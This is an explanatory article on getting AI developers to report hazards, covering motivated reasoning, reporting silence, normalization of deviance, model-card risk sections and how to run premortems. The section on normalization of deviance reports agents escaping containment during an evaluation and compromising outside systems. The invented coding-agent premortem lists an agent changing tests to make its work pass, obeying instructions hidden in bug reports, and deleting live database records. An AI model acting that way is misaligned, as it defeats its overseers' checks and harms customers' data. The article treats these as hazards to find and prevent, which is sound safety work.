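# Getting AI developers to report hazards in their own systems: premortems, anonymous reporting, blameless postmortems and case-based training

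## Why developers leave hazards in their own systems unreported

Hazard reporting means that the people who build or run a system record how it could cause harm and pass that record to somebody who can do something about it. Aviation, medicine and engineering have organized ways of doing this. AI companies need them too, because the people who train an AI system, test it or build it into a product are the first to see much of what can go wrong with it. They often know of a problem, or could identify one if they thought it through, but nobody else hears about it.

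Four structured methods are meant to get developers to share what they know about hazards in their systems. In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has failed and each member writes down why. A reporting channel can be anonymous, so that nobody can identify who wrote a report, or confidential, so that only the recipient knows. A blameless postmortem is a written review of an incident, meant to find causes in the system without punishing the people involved. In case-based training, engineers study real or realistic incidents in detail. Which of these methods is worth using depends on why developers are not reporting the hazards they know about.

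A hazard is a property of a system or its use that could lead to harm. A hazard finding is a recorded claim that a particular system has a particular hazard. An example is "Our support bot sometimes shows one customer's address to another customer with the same surname," a problem somebody can fix. "Chatbots can leak private data" is too general to count as a hazard finding.

Fixing the leak, though, takes four steps. Someone has to notice it, and someone has to judge that it is serious and not a fluke of one odd test. That person then has to tell someone with the power to change the product, who has to act on the report.

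Motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without realizing it, mainly interferes with noticing and judging. Organizational pressure (deadlines, incentives, hierarchy, fear of punishment) mainly interferes with telling and acting. A method can therefore fix one problem without affecting the other. An anonymous channel is a great help to an engineer who is afraid of the boss, but no help to one who sincerely believes that the address leak was a fluke. An exercise that makes the whole team take the leak seriously achieves little if everyone then decides that the week before launch is a bad time to bring it up.

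The division is rough, because deadlines make people think hastily as well as keep quiet, and managers who receive a report have their own hopes about what it will mean.

### Noticing a hazard and judging it serious

Most psychologists who study motivated reasoning still start from Kunda's 1990 review of experiments, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda argues that people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they manage to build one. But they recall the facts and rules of inference that support that conclusion, and don't realize they would have recalled different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. They keep what Kunda, following earlier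 researchers, calls an "illusion of objectivity".

In one of Kunda's own experiments, the readers who doubted the evidence were the ones who stood to lose something if it was true. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Heavy and light caffeine drinkers among the men did not differ in this way, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine as the women had.

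In a later experiment with Sherman, Kunda asked readers to assess the methods of a caffeine study. Readers threatened by its conclusion listed fewer strengths and rated the methods lower, but they could still tell the strong parts from the weak ones. An engineer looking at a bad test result is in much the same position. The engineer might object that the sample was small, that the prompt was unrealistic, or that no real user would do what the test did. Each objection may be sound, but the same engineer would probably not have raised it against a good result.

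Accuracy goals help, within limits. People who expect to justify their judgments to others rely less on first impressions and stereotypes. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, this expectation reduced bias when participants learned of it before they saw the evidence, but not when they learned of it afterwards, even if they had yet to give their verdict. This is a reason to tell a team, before the test results come in, that it will have to defend its risk assessment. Unlike engineers, though, the participants in those experiments had no stake in the answer. Accuracy goals also do little for people who don't know a better way to reason. In one experiment they made judgments worse, because participants who thought harder gave weight to irrelevant details.

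More recent work keeps the core of Kunda's account but is less certain about some of the details. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) conclude that motivated reasoning most clearly affects how people evaluate information once they have it. The tendency to remember welcome facts better is small and varies a lot between studies. They also find that ambiguous evidence encourages motivated reasoning. This is a problem for AI, where it is often unclear whether a strange output is a warning sign or noise.

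Hutmacher and colleagues' most important caution is that a judgment that looks biased may come from an honest prior belief, because people usually already believe what they want to be true. They describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate the effects of belief and desire. Participants stated what they believed about a policy and, separately, whether they supported it, then rated the quality of an invented study, some without seeing its results. Belief and desire both contributed to the bias. A developer who has watched a system pass a thousand tests has a decent reason to doubt a single report that it is dangerous, and an outside observer can't tell how much of that doubt comes from the test results and how much from hoping the system is safe.

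*Bright and Dark Imagining*, by Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues, draws on 69 interviews from 2018 and 2019 about how people who build AI deal with the thought that it might do harm. Sixty-four were with engineers, researchers and other creators, and five were with executives. About half of the creators mostly did what the researchers call bright imagining. They pictured the good their work would do, placed the harms in a distant future or blamed them on bad users, and left the moral questions to regulators and ethicists. One, who worked on models of how proteins dock, kept such questions at the back of the mind and admitted that giving them more weight might have meant choosing a different field. About 30 percent of the creators mostly did dark imagining, in which they pictured specific harms from their own project and felt responsible for preventing them.

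The interviewees said that the kind of surprise they met in their work made them more hopeful or more worried about AI. Surprises at the keyboard, such as a chess program making an unexpectedly clever move, encouraged hope. Worry followed surprises from outside. An engineer on a healthcare robot saw fear in the eyes of the first test users, and an intern who found in testing that an image classifier was miscounting pedestrians and bicycles began to worry about people in wheelchairs. In these cases, people noticed a hazard because they had left their desks. This explanation is plausible, but the interviewees were looking back, and many of them were recruited through colleagues. None of their organizations then had an established way of handling the consequences of AI, whereas the large laboratories now do. Hagtvedt and colleagues also asked about distant harm in general, and a developer who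 is vague about the fate of human labour in thirty years may still be scrupulous about a defect in next week's release.

### Telling someone, and being heard

Employee silence means knowingly withholding a concern from people who could act on it, which excludes anyone who has already talked themselves out of the concern. Researchers who study software projects have mostly treated silence as the MUM effect (from "keeping mum"), a person's reluctance to pass on bad news. Park's dissertation, *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, considers the MUM effect alongside whistle-blowing and organizational silence, two other lines of research on the same behaviour.

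Experiments usually give participants a description of a troubled project and a role in it, then ask what they would report. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) varied two features of the situation, including how much damage would follow if the participant said nothing and the project failed. They looked separately at reporting inside the company and outside it. The design is based on a model of whistle-blowing in which a person first decides that somebody ought to report the problem, then feels personally responsible for reporting it, and then becomes willing to do so.

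Fifteen years later Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly, and only part of the chain held. Participants who thought that somebody ought to report the bad news felt more responsible for reporting it themselves, but only to people inside the company. Those who saw more risk in the project were not necessarily more likely to say that its status should be reported, and perceiving wrongdoing did not significantly increase participants' sense of responsibility. This is a problem for safety teams that plan to convince engineers that the risks are large, because an engineer can agree and still not conclude that anyone needs to be told. Petter and colleagues suggest that company scandals and the laws that followed may have changed how people respond, so both studies may have been right when they were done.

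Willingness to report a problem can depend on who is at fault and how urgent the problem is. Park, Im and Keil (2008) varied both in a laboratory experiment, described in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*. When an outside vendor was at fault, a client's employee could become more likely to report the problem to management, provided that the vendor could not hide it altogether. Stressing that there was little time to correct defects before delivery could also make people more willing to report. If the effect of blame carries over to AI development, developers who build on somebody else's model should find it easier to report a flaw they inherited than one they introduced themselves, so the flaws they introduced deserve more attention from whoever designs the reporting channel.

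These effects may not be the same size in an AI team, because participants in a role-play don't risk losing a bonus or annoying a real manager. The bad news in these experiments was also about a failing project, which could harm the company, whereas an AI hazard often harms people outside it.

Even when developers report a hazard, decision-makers may ignore it, which researchers call the deaf effect. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants ignored bad news from people whose role did not include reporting it, or whom they did not find credible. A junior engineer who finds a hazard outside their own component has no such role and quite possibly lacks credibility too. Anonymous reports could be ignored for a similar reason, since the recipient cannot check who sent them.

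Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without being punished or humiliated. It most directly affects whether people voice concerns they already have. A team that has it may appear to make more errors because its members report more of them. Amy Edmondson found, for example, that better-led hospital units reported more medication errors. But psychological safety doesn't help when nobody has a concern to raise, and it gives the person who speaks up no power over the release date.

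### How a warning sign becomes normal

Sometimes a hazard goes unreported even though everybody knows about it and nobody is hiding it. In a 1996 study of the *Challenger* disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind such cases the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because no disaster has yet followed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells the *Challenger* case and applies the idea to AI companies.

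For years before 1986, engineers had documented erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable. Engineers had once had to show that a flight was safe, but under pressure from several launch delays, the burden of proof shifted to anyone who wanted to stop a flight. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued in an emergency teleconference against launching the next morning, because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might fail. The launch went ahead, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

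The engineers had noticed the hazard and told the people in charge, so a confidential hotline would have added nothing that night. Over the preceding years, people had misjudged the hazard. In Vaughan's account, those who approved the launch sincerely believed that it was safe. Organizational pressure had lasted so long that it had changed what people thought, so pressure and motivated reasoning can't be neatly separated in this case.

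Barkett and colleagues find a different failure in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators had got into the habit of handling routine anomalies informally, without reporting them, because nobody could run a plant while treating every anomaly as a possible crisis. This can happen even when nobody is afraid to report. An AI team with a long queue of odd model outputs may be tempted to handle them the same way.

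The paper names four mechanisms and examines AI development for each. Production pressure comes from competition between laboratories and between the United States and China. False assurance from past success arises when a company treats a model's good test scores and uneventful release as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe. Structural secrecy means that ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it, as when a safety team's findings never reach the executives who decide on a release. Independent oversight erodes, or never forms, when companies write, run and enforce their own safety rules. As a sign that the danger is real, the paper cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised outside systems.

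The parallel is weaker evidence than it sounds. The paper's three cases (the third is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes) were chosen because they were disasters, so they can't be used to estimate how often organizations drift in the same way and get away with it. The relevant properties of an AI model are also much harder to measure than those of an O-ring. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", since safety researchers leaving and companies rewriting their safety policies would fit both normalization and learning. They propose checking whether policy revisions follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest normalization. The policies and their revisions are public, so people outside the companies can check this.

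### What AI developers check, and what they write down

Developers say that hazards matter when asked. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied people who build software on models that others have trained. It drew on 18 interviews and a survey of 86 people, and compared the answers with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI in use. In the survey, 97 percent rated safety risks in the data used to adapt a model as very or extremely important. Irresponsible or unintended use of the software was the lowest-rated concern, but it still averaged 4.21 out of 5 and figured in 30.9 percent of the incidents.

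Practice was less consistent. Only three of the 18 interviewees talked about examining what was in the datasets, and only three about working out who the users would be and what might be sensitive for them. One team tested a language model by checking whether its answers to some randomly chosen questions were safe. Collecting users' feedback on safety was the least common practice in the survey, and about one respondent in eight never did it. Organizational pressure seems to be part of the reason, since 74 percent agreed that they were short of money and time, and 83 percent that they were short of people. One interviewee mentioned using disclaimers in the documentation to avoid responsibility for safety breaches, so people can document a hazard without intending anyone to fix it.

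High importance ratings do not show that developers would notice a hazard on their own, because the survey named the hazards before asking how important they were. The interviewees were also not a random sample. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to get 13 interviews, and found the other five interviewees through their own network. They did not link any developer to any incident, so the figures cannot show whether the people who skipped a check were the ones whose software did harm.

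The largest source of what developers write down unprompted is the model card, a document that accompanies a published model and describes its uses and limits. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected all 461,181 cards on Hugging Face as of July 2024. Only 64,116, or 14 percent, had a section on risks, down from 17 percent in a 2022 snapshot. About 85 percent of those sections contained no real information, mostly because the author had left the template's request for risk details unchanged, and 96 percent were exact duplicates of one another. Removing the duplicates left 2,672 cards.

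They used GPT-4o to extract and sort the risks, and checked samples by hand. Then they compared the risks developers mentioned with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database.

| Kind of risk | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
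| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about how the model itself might fall short, which was reasonable because such failures account for about half of the incidents. They left a large gap on malicious use, especially fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Even when a model card touched on malicious use, the wording could be too vague to help. One entry for a text-to-video model reads "outputs realistic faces", with no mention of deepfake scams.

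The exact percentages are uncertain. Gao and colleagues sorted almost the same set of incidents and put 50.3 percent under unreliable models, while Rao and colleagues put 24 percent under system failures. The categories differ, and Gao's team often gave one incident several labels. The incidents also come from news reports, which are more likely to cover a deepfake fraud than a model that does badly on long texts. Still, both teams used different methods and found that developers gave misuse less attention than its prominence in the incident record would suggest.

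The cards give no grounds for reading the missing 18 percentage points as concealment. A developer may have left fraud out because it never came to mind, which Rao and colleagues think likely because it is hard to predict what strangers will do with a model. Or the developer may have thought of it but decided it was the user's responsibility, raised it in an internal document that outsiders can't see, or kept quiet because a frank risk section might put people off. An untouched template suggests that the developer never began to consider the question. Telling these explanations apart would require asking the developers what they knew when they filled in the cards, but the researchers worked only from public documents and did not contact them.

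## How to run a premortem on an AI system

In a premortem, somebody asks the developers what they know while there is still time to change the system. Simply inviting concerns rarely works. Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised the method, demonstrated this to a class in 2022. He gave people time to read the day's agenda, then asked for questions or comments, and nobody spoke. When he asked who had privately questioned the agenda, hands shot up. McDermott, who works at the research organization MITRE and was in the audience, had noticed that the order of events was odd but had assumed that Klein must have a reason.

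A premortem begins with an announcement that the project has already failed. Klein set out the steps in a 2003 book, *The Power of Intuition*, which the US National Weather Service (NWS) condensed into a handout, *The Pre-Mortem*. He gave a shorter version in a 2007 magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. The most detailed manual is *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), from the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members work at US Department of Energy sites. It describes the practice at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina.

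### The steps and what each is for

The session starts with a briefing, usually from the project manager. EFCOG wants it to cover the first period of operation as well as the building work, so that people also think about weaknesses that only appear in use. For an AI system, the briefing should say what data and tools the model can reach, who will use it and what will change after release. Otherwise, someone who prepares training data, for example, can't spot a hazard in permissions that nobody has described to them.

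Next, the leader or a facilitator declares the failure. In Klein's 2003 version, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a complete disaster, but not the reasons for it. At Savannah River, the facilitator describes lawsuits, dismissals and former teammates who avoid each other's eyes in the street. This step is meant to counter motivated reasoning. According to the NWS handout, people who worry about a plan in the ordinary way still assume that it will work, which limits the problems they think of.

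Declaring the failure also removes the burden of proof that fell on the *Challenger* engineers. Nobody can dismiss a concern with "that could never happen", as Brookings' *Imagining failure to attain success* points out in its explanation of a premortem on AI in education. In a 1989 experiment, people asked to imagine that a failure had already happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it, as Collins notes in *The premortem*. Klein and EFCOG both present this figure as people being 30 percent better at identifying reasons or risks, but more reasons are not necessarily better ones.

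Everyone then works alone and in silence, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. Klein especially wants reasons that people would normally leave out as impolitic. The 2003 version allows three minutes. EFCOG allows up to 20, and suggests moving on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing (one person in a team of eight). The longer time suits AI systems better because explaining how a model might do harm can take several sentences. Silence keeps the most talkative people from choosing the subject. It also helps with two other problems of group discussion that Ader, Raymundo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Education Research*: people think of fewer ideas while listening to someone else, and some leave the thinking to others.

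The facilitator then goes round the table. Each person reads out one reason, the facilitator writes it where everyone can see it, and the rounds continue until nobody has any left. EFCOG argues for taking turns because a first speaker who read out a whole list could name everybody else's reasons, leaving them with no stake in the result.

Klein gives an example of what can emerge when everyone takes a turn to speak in a premortem. A team was planning software to give military air-campaign planners advanced algorithms. One member, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, pointed out that one of the algorithms wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so it would take hours to run when users needed quick results. The algorithm's developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team used the shortcut, and the project did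 well. This anecdote comes from the premortem's inventor, and nobody knows what would have happened without the premortem, but the team did learn about a problem and a solution that its members had kept to themselves.

The next step is to plan responses to the reasons listed. Klein's 2007 article leaves this to the project manager after the session, whereas EFCOG has the whole team do it together and write a response under each risk. EFCOG's approach is safer for hazards because the manager might not think to ask the person who has the fix, and a manager working alone can quietly drop an item. McDermott also gives participants two minutes to write down what they themselves could do to prevent the failure. This is useful because people can agree that somebody should act without feeling responsible for acting.

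The team ranks the risks next, because a list of thirty is easy to ignore. At Savannah River, each person gets the same number of stickers, say three, and puts them on the risks that worry them most. But votes measure how many people share a concern, so a hazard that only one engineer understands may get a single sticker. Anyone with evidence for a risk should be able to keep it near the top whatever the vote.

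Finally, the team records the results in the risk register, the project's list of known risks, with an owner and a response for each. In Klein's 2003 version, the team reviews the list every three or four months. For an AI product, it is better to review it when the model, tools or permissions change than on a fixed schedule.

### When to hold it, whom to invite and who speaks first

EFCOG recommends an early session, because people feel less guilty about criticizing a plan before their colleagues have put much work into it. But the team has to know the plan well enough to criticize it. ShadowBox Training's *Pre-mortem*, from Klein's firm, puts the exercise at the kickoff meeting. That is too early to be the only session for an AI system, because some of a model's faults show up only once it has been trained and tested. It makes more sense to hold one premortem before the team settles the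 training data and permissions, and another when it has test results but can still remove a feature or postpone the release.

EFCOG invites somebody from each part of the project, plus a "wild card", an experienced person from outside it who is likely to challenge the status quo. An AI team should include someone from customer support, who hears about surprises that developers never hear about. A good wild card would be a colleague who deals with fraud or abuse, since malicious use was the largest gap in developers' model cards. EFCOG also allows a representative of the client, the Department of Energy. An AI company should be more careful about inviting a customer or an investor, because engineers have good reasons to keep quiet in front of them.

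An AI team could hold separate premortem interviews with a few customers or with the contractors who label its data. In *Adaptation of the brainwriting premortem technique*, Rabin, Cain and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 patients and 8 health workers about a COVID-19 testing programme in San Diego. In interviews of 15 to 30 minutes, each person imagined that the programme had failed, listed the reasons, picked the three most important and suggested solutions.

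Advice differs on whether the leader should speak first. Klein has the project manager read the first reason, and McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a project leader who went first to show that the meeting was about honest disclosure. But in a field experiment with 19 university residence teams, Anderson and Balzer (*The Effects of Timing of Leaders' Opinions on Problem-Solving Groups*, 1991) found that teams whose leaders held back their opinions came up with more solutions, which raters judged more feasible. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) found that formal leaders who feel powerful dominate the conversation, and their teams then communicate less and perform worse.

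The two sides are compatible, because the leader's opinion can do different harm at different stages. By the time the reading starts, everyone has written a list, so the leader can only influence what they dare to read out. If the leader starts with a reason that is their own fault ("I set the launch date before we had any security results"), others will probably find it easier to read out theirs. The discussion of responses is much closer to what Anderson and Balzer studied, so the leader should speak last during that stage.

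Gilmartin, Lippman and colleagues, in *How will the Rural Transitions Nurse Program fail?*, used a written, non-verbal premortem at five US veterans' facilities to make everyone comfortable contributing. Even when slips are unsigned, a premortem needs the full rotation, with every slip read out, because people may not say what they have written. In a small study by Ader and colleagues, neurology residents wrote down which tests they would order and then discussed the case. The most junior residents wrote about six tests each, roughly as many as their seniors, but mentioned an average of only 1.6 in the discussion, compared with about three for the others. Writing first did not make the diagnoses more accurate.

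In a team of eight, an unsigned slip gives little protection, since often only one person could have known what is on it. The writer also loses the credit, which is part of the appeal. McDermott remembers the excitement of offering an idea that no one else had considered. A reasonable compromise is for people to read out their own reasons and then type one more, unsigned, for the facilitator to read. A remote team can use a shared spreadsheet, as in *Implementation Strategies Applied in Communities Matching Process (ISAC Match)* (2026), where each participant filled in an assigned tab, then read the others' tabs and added ideas.

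The wording of the imagined failure probably matters more than the rest of the procedure. Premortems usually start from a project that failed, and people explain such failures with budgets and delays. In the example from McKinsey Quarterly, the team's biggest worries were getting resources and approvals and persuading people to learn a new system, none of which is a hazard. An AI system can sell well and still hurt people, so the imagined failure has to include harm to somebody. The leader should also give a date and the scale of the damage, but not the cause, because if the leader announces that the agent leaked customers' passwords, everyone will write about passwords.

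A team that can't agree on what would count as a disaster can start the premortem with that question. *Beyond Surviving*, the Developer Success Lab's template for engineering teams adopting AI coding tools, has participants spend five minutes describing what failure would look like in twelve months. They then vote for the three most serious groups of answers before looking for causes. The exercise takes 90 to 120 minutes.

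### An invented example

The team, product and figures in this example are invented. A team of eight is a month away from releasing a coding agent. A customer gives the agent a bug report, and the agent edits the customer's code, runs tests in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and proposes a change for a human to approve. The team has a product lead, an engineering manager, two engineers who build the agent, and one person each from evaluation, infrastructure, security and customer support. An engineer from another product runs the premortem and doesn't vote.

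The facilitator reads out the failure statement:

> It is six months after the release. This morning we switched the agent off for every customer. Several of them have permanently lost records, and private details about their users are on the internet. This went on for weeks before anyone here understood it. Write down why it happened.

After ten minutes of silence, the slips include these:

- "The agent couldn't fix the bug, so it changed the test."
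- "Somebody hid instructions in a bug report and the agent followed them."
- "Our model supplier changed the model without telling us."
- "The setup script copies the customer's live database password into the sandbox. I wrote it that way in the spring to save time."
- "Customers stopped reading the changes before approving them."
- "Security."

The facilitator asks the person who wrote the last slip what happened, and the answer is another case of hidden instructions. The team merges the duplicates, and each person places three stickers.

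| Merged entry | People who wrote it | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changes or deletes tests to make its work pass | 3 | 7 |
| Agent obeys instructions hidden in a bug report | 4 | 6 |
| Sandbox contains the live database password | 1 | 5 |
| Customers approve changes without reading them | 4 | 3 |
| Supplier changes the model without notice | 5 | 2 |
| Our tests cover only small code projects | 2 | 1 |

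Before the discussion, participants blame the supplier most often. Only the infrastructure engineer mentions the password, and it comes third in the vote, even though it is the only entry about a flaw its author already knows exists.

A hurried team might record it as "Agent may affect customer data. Response: improve security. Owner: everyone." Nobody can check that entry or tell when the work is finished. A usable one would read:

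> The setup script copies the customer's live database password into the sandbox, so an agent testing a database change can delete live records. In Tuesday's trial on our own account, the agent deleted 212 of them. The infrastructure engineer is responsible for replacing the password with one that opens only a copy of the database, and for repeating the trial by the 14th. We won't release until the repeat trial leaves the live records untouched.

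This entry is a hazard finding. Another engineer can tell from the mechanism where to look, and the trial result makes it hard to dismiss the risk as speculative. Some entries will have no evidence yet, and these should name a test that could provide it and a date for running that test. For the hidden instructions, the security engineer could plant commands in fifty bug reports and count how often the agent obeys.

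A premortem also needs to explain how organizational causes would lead to failure. Thomson Reuters published an imagined failure of an AI-agent pilot at a law firm, in which human reviewers approved workflows they couldn't follow. That is more specific than "human oversight failed". A firm worried about this failure can ask a few reviewers to explain what they have just approved.

### How the exercise goes wrong

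Sometimes every reason the team lists lies outside it, with the supplier, a regulator or a careless customer. This may be self-serving attribution, which means blaming one's failures on causes outside one's control. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that premortems made individuals do this more. In the Developer Success Lab's template, people can list outside causes but then ask how they can manage the effects. For example, "the supplier changed the model" becomes "we don't rerun our tests when the model changes", which the team can fix itself.

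A list with nothing on it that would delay the release is also suspicious, though the system may be ready. In the NWS handout, Klein complains that teams often do ordinary problem analysis on the unspoken understanding that nobody will find a showstopper. A premortem held a month before launch can easily have the same problem. The facilitator can ask everyone to write one more slip, describing a finding that would make them postpone the release. If nobody can think of one, the team has no standard for deciding that the system is unsafe.

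Participants may also all hand in the same three risks. This may be because the failure statement gave away the cause, or because they all know the same things and need a wild card. The facilitator merges duplicates, so the finished list won't show the repetition. Somebody should keep the original slips and compare them.

The clearest sign that a premortem isn't working is that the plan stays the same. Brookings warns that people can go through a premortem and then choose to do nothing. The San Diego testing programme is a better model. Rabin and colleagues report changes in response to seven suggestions from patients and eleven from health workers, and many of those changes were to how people received their results. An AI team can compare its release plan from the day before the session with the one a week later. If no test, permission or date has changed, the session probably achieved little.

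### Letting a language model write the list

A premortem meeting is likely to benefit a team more than reading a list of failures generated by a language model, even though a model can write a plausible list in seconds. Klein claimed in 2007 that people who point out a weakness nobody else has mentioned feel valued, and that their colleagues learn from them. He also claimed that the exercise makes the team more alert to early signs of trouble and makes people who are too invested in the project less reckless. An engineer who admits to a shortcut may also make it easier for the next one to admit something, which a model can't do on their behalf.

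In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), one student imagined an AI as a "virtual investor" who would question the team's proposal. Another objected that an AI can't take responsibility for what it says and so shouldn't count as a team member. By that reasoning, an AI can play the critic in a premortem, but it can't own an entry in the risk register.

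Putting the word "premortem" in a prompt doesn't seem to help much by itself. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a prompt that combined scenario analysis with a premortem, and it did not significantly improve the models' forecasts. This result may not apply to finding hazards, which is a different task from forecasting, or to current models, which are much stronger.

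A model can discover some of what engineers have kept to themselves. An agent with access to the invented team's code could find the copied password by reading the setup script, perhaps before the script's author mentioned it. It would not know about a customer's phone complaint that nobody wrote down.

The best argument for using both people and AI comes from *Farsight* (2024), a tool for people building AI applications. It shows them reports of past incidents involving similar applications, along with AI-generated examples of uses, affected people and harms that they can edit. After using it, participants could think of more harms on their own, and many had shifted from thinking about the AI feature in general to thinking about particular uses and people. The harms they listed were no more severe or likely on average, so the tool widened their search but didn't make them better at finding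 the worst problems. *RiskLens* (2026) extends the idea by ranking past incidents for the team to consider, based on the product's technical, operational and user-facing attributes.

A team can also compare its own list with an AI's, as Veinott and Lehman (2024) did in *Adaptive Planning* with students' and GPT-4's evaluations of the same plan. The team should write its list first. If people see the AI's list first, they may rely on it instead of thinking for themselves, or write variations on what they have just read. None of these studies tested the order, but the reason for writing in silence applies here too. After the rotation, the facilitator can read out any items on the AI's list that the team missed and ask who will take on each one.

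## What the premortem experiments show

Only a few researchers have tested premortems in controlled experiments. They mostly measured how many reasons people gave for a failure, or how confident people were in a plan, and a company can't tell from either measure whether its developers will report more hazards. Two experiments used more relevant measures. In one, experts judged the risks teams had found, and in the other, researchers counted the mistakes teams made while carrying out their plans. The main evidence against the method is a set of studies in which people doing a premortem tended to blame the imagined failure on things they couldn't control.

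### More reasons

In the 1989 experiment behind the 30 percent figure, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. The first group gave more reasons for the event, but Collins points out that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

The claim has become stronger as people have repeated it. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) gave designers of machine-learning systems much the same version as Klein's, which is about correctly identifying reasons. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a 2026 health paper, turns it into a 30 percent gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre Mortem* tells readers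 that they have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes" if they imagine that an event has already occurred. These last two versions are about predicting the future rather than explaining an event assumed to have happened. A safety lead who believed them might treat a premortem's list as a forecast, but the experiment only gives grounds for expecting a longer list.

A longer list is useful because people can't investigate a hazard that no one has written down. But a premortem may not produce a longer list than other ways of imagining a disaster. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared it with a worst-case method, in which people imagine the worst scenario for a plan. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, with no statistically significant difference. When 82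 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them, those using the premortem gave more reasons. In both experiments, people gave different kinds of reasons depending on the method they used.

The experiment with 72 people more closely matches the situation of an AI team, which examines its own plan, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest difference. A team that already asks what the worst thing its system could do is might therefore get different reasons from a premortem, but not many more, which would be an argument for doing both.

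### Less confidence

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students in five conditions assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Those who imagined the plan had already failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. The students who listed only cons were also looking for faults, so looking for faults can't explain the whole drop. Veinott and colleagues attributed the rest to imagining the failure as certain.

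The students then came up with solutions, and confidence rose again, most of all among those who had done the premortem. That may have been justified, since they had improved the plan. But an AI team could feel equally reassured after writing down a fix for every hazard, before it has implemented any of the fixes. If the team decides whether to release the system that same afternoon, the premortem may have done little to make it more cautious.

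In a smaller 2020 experiment, reported in *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to picture an email from their university's IT department about a possible security breach, giving them five days to change their passwords or lose access to the network. Some students did a premortem, imagining that this plan had failed completely. Others imagined that it had succeeded completely, or did an unrelated task. Confidence, on a 0 to 100 scale, fell most after the premortem (p = .024, d = 0.81, an effect psychologists usually call large). Imagining success made no significant difference compared with the unrelated task. A typical condition had fewer than twenty students, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

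Keysor and colleagues also had 43 students do premortems either alone or in a group, and found no significant difference in confidence. The F and p values they report for this comparison don't match, but neither would be significant. This result isn't a good reason for an AI team to skip the meeting, because the students had all read the same email and had no private information to share. On an AI team, an infrastructure engineer knows things about the sandbox that the product lead doesn't.

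Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Explaining an imagined outcome tends to make it seem more likely, whether or not it is, so a premortem could also make people doubt a sound plan. The students in these two experiments assessed plans without carrying them out, so nobody can check whether their lower ratings were more accurate. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that participants can use the exercise to water down a plan, or drag it out in a futile effort to minimize every risk. An AI company may still prefer to be too cautious, because a needless delay usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous system.

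### Better risks and fewer mistakes

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) provide the best evidence, in *How to catch a black swan*, that a premortem makes a list of risks better as well as longer. They randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. Every team then read the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse, which goes off on impact. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

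A panel of senior faculty members scored the results blind. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility, and a recommended change if it scored above 70 for both creativity and usefulness. The premortem teams identified significantly more high-quality risks and recommended more effective changes. They were also better at finding "black swans", potentially catastrophic risks that are hard to predict. The torpedo plan came from a real project, so the panel could check the teams' lists against dangers that the people on that project had missed. The premortem outperformed brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests in Gallop's dissertation on the experiment.

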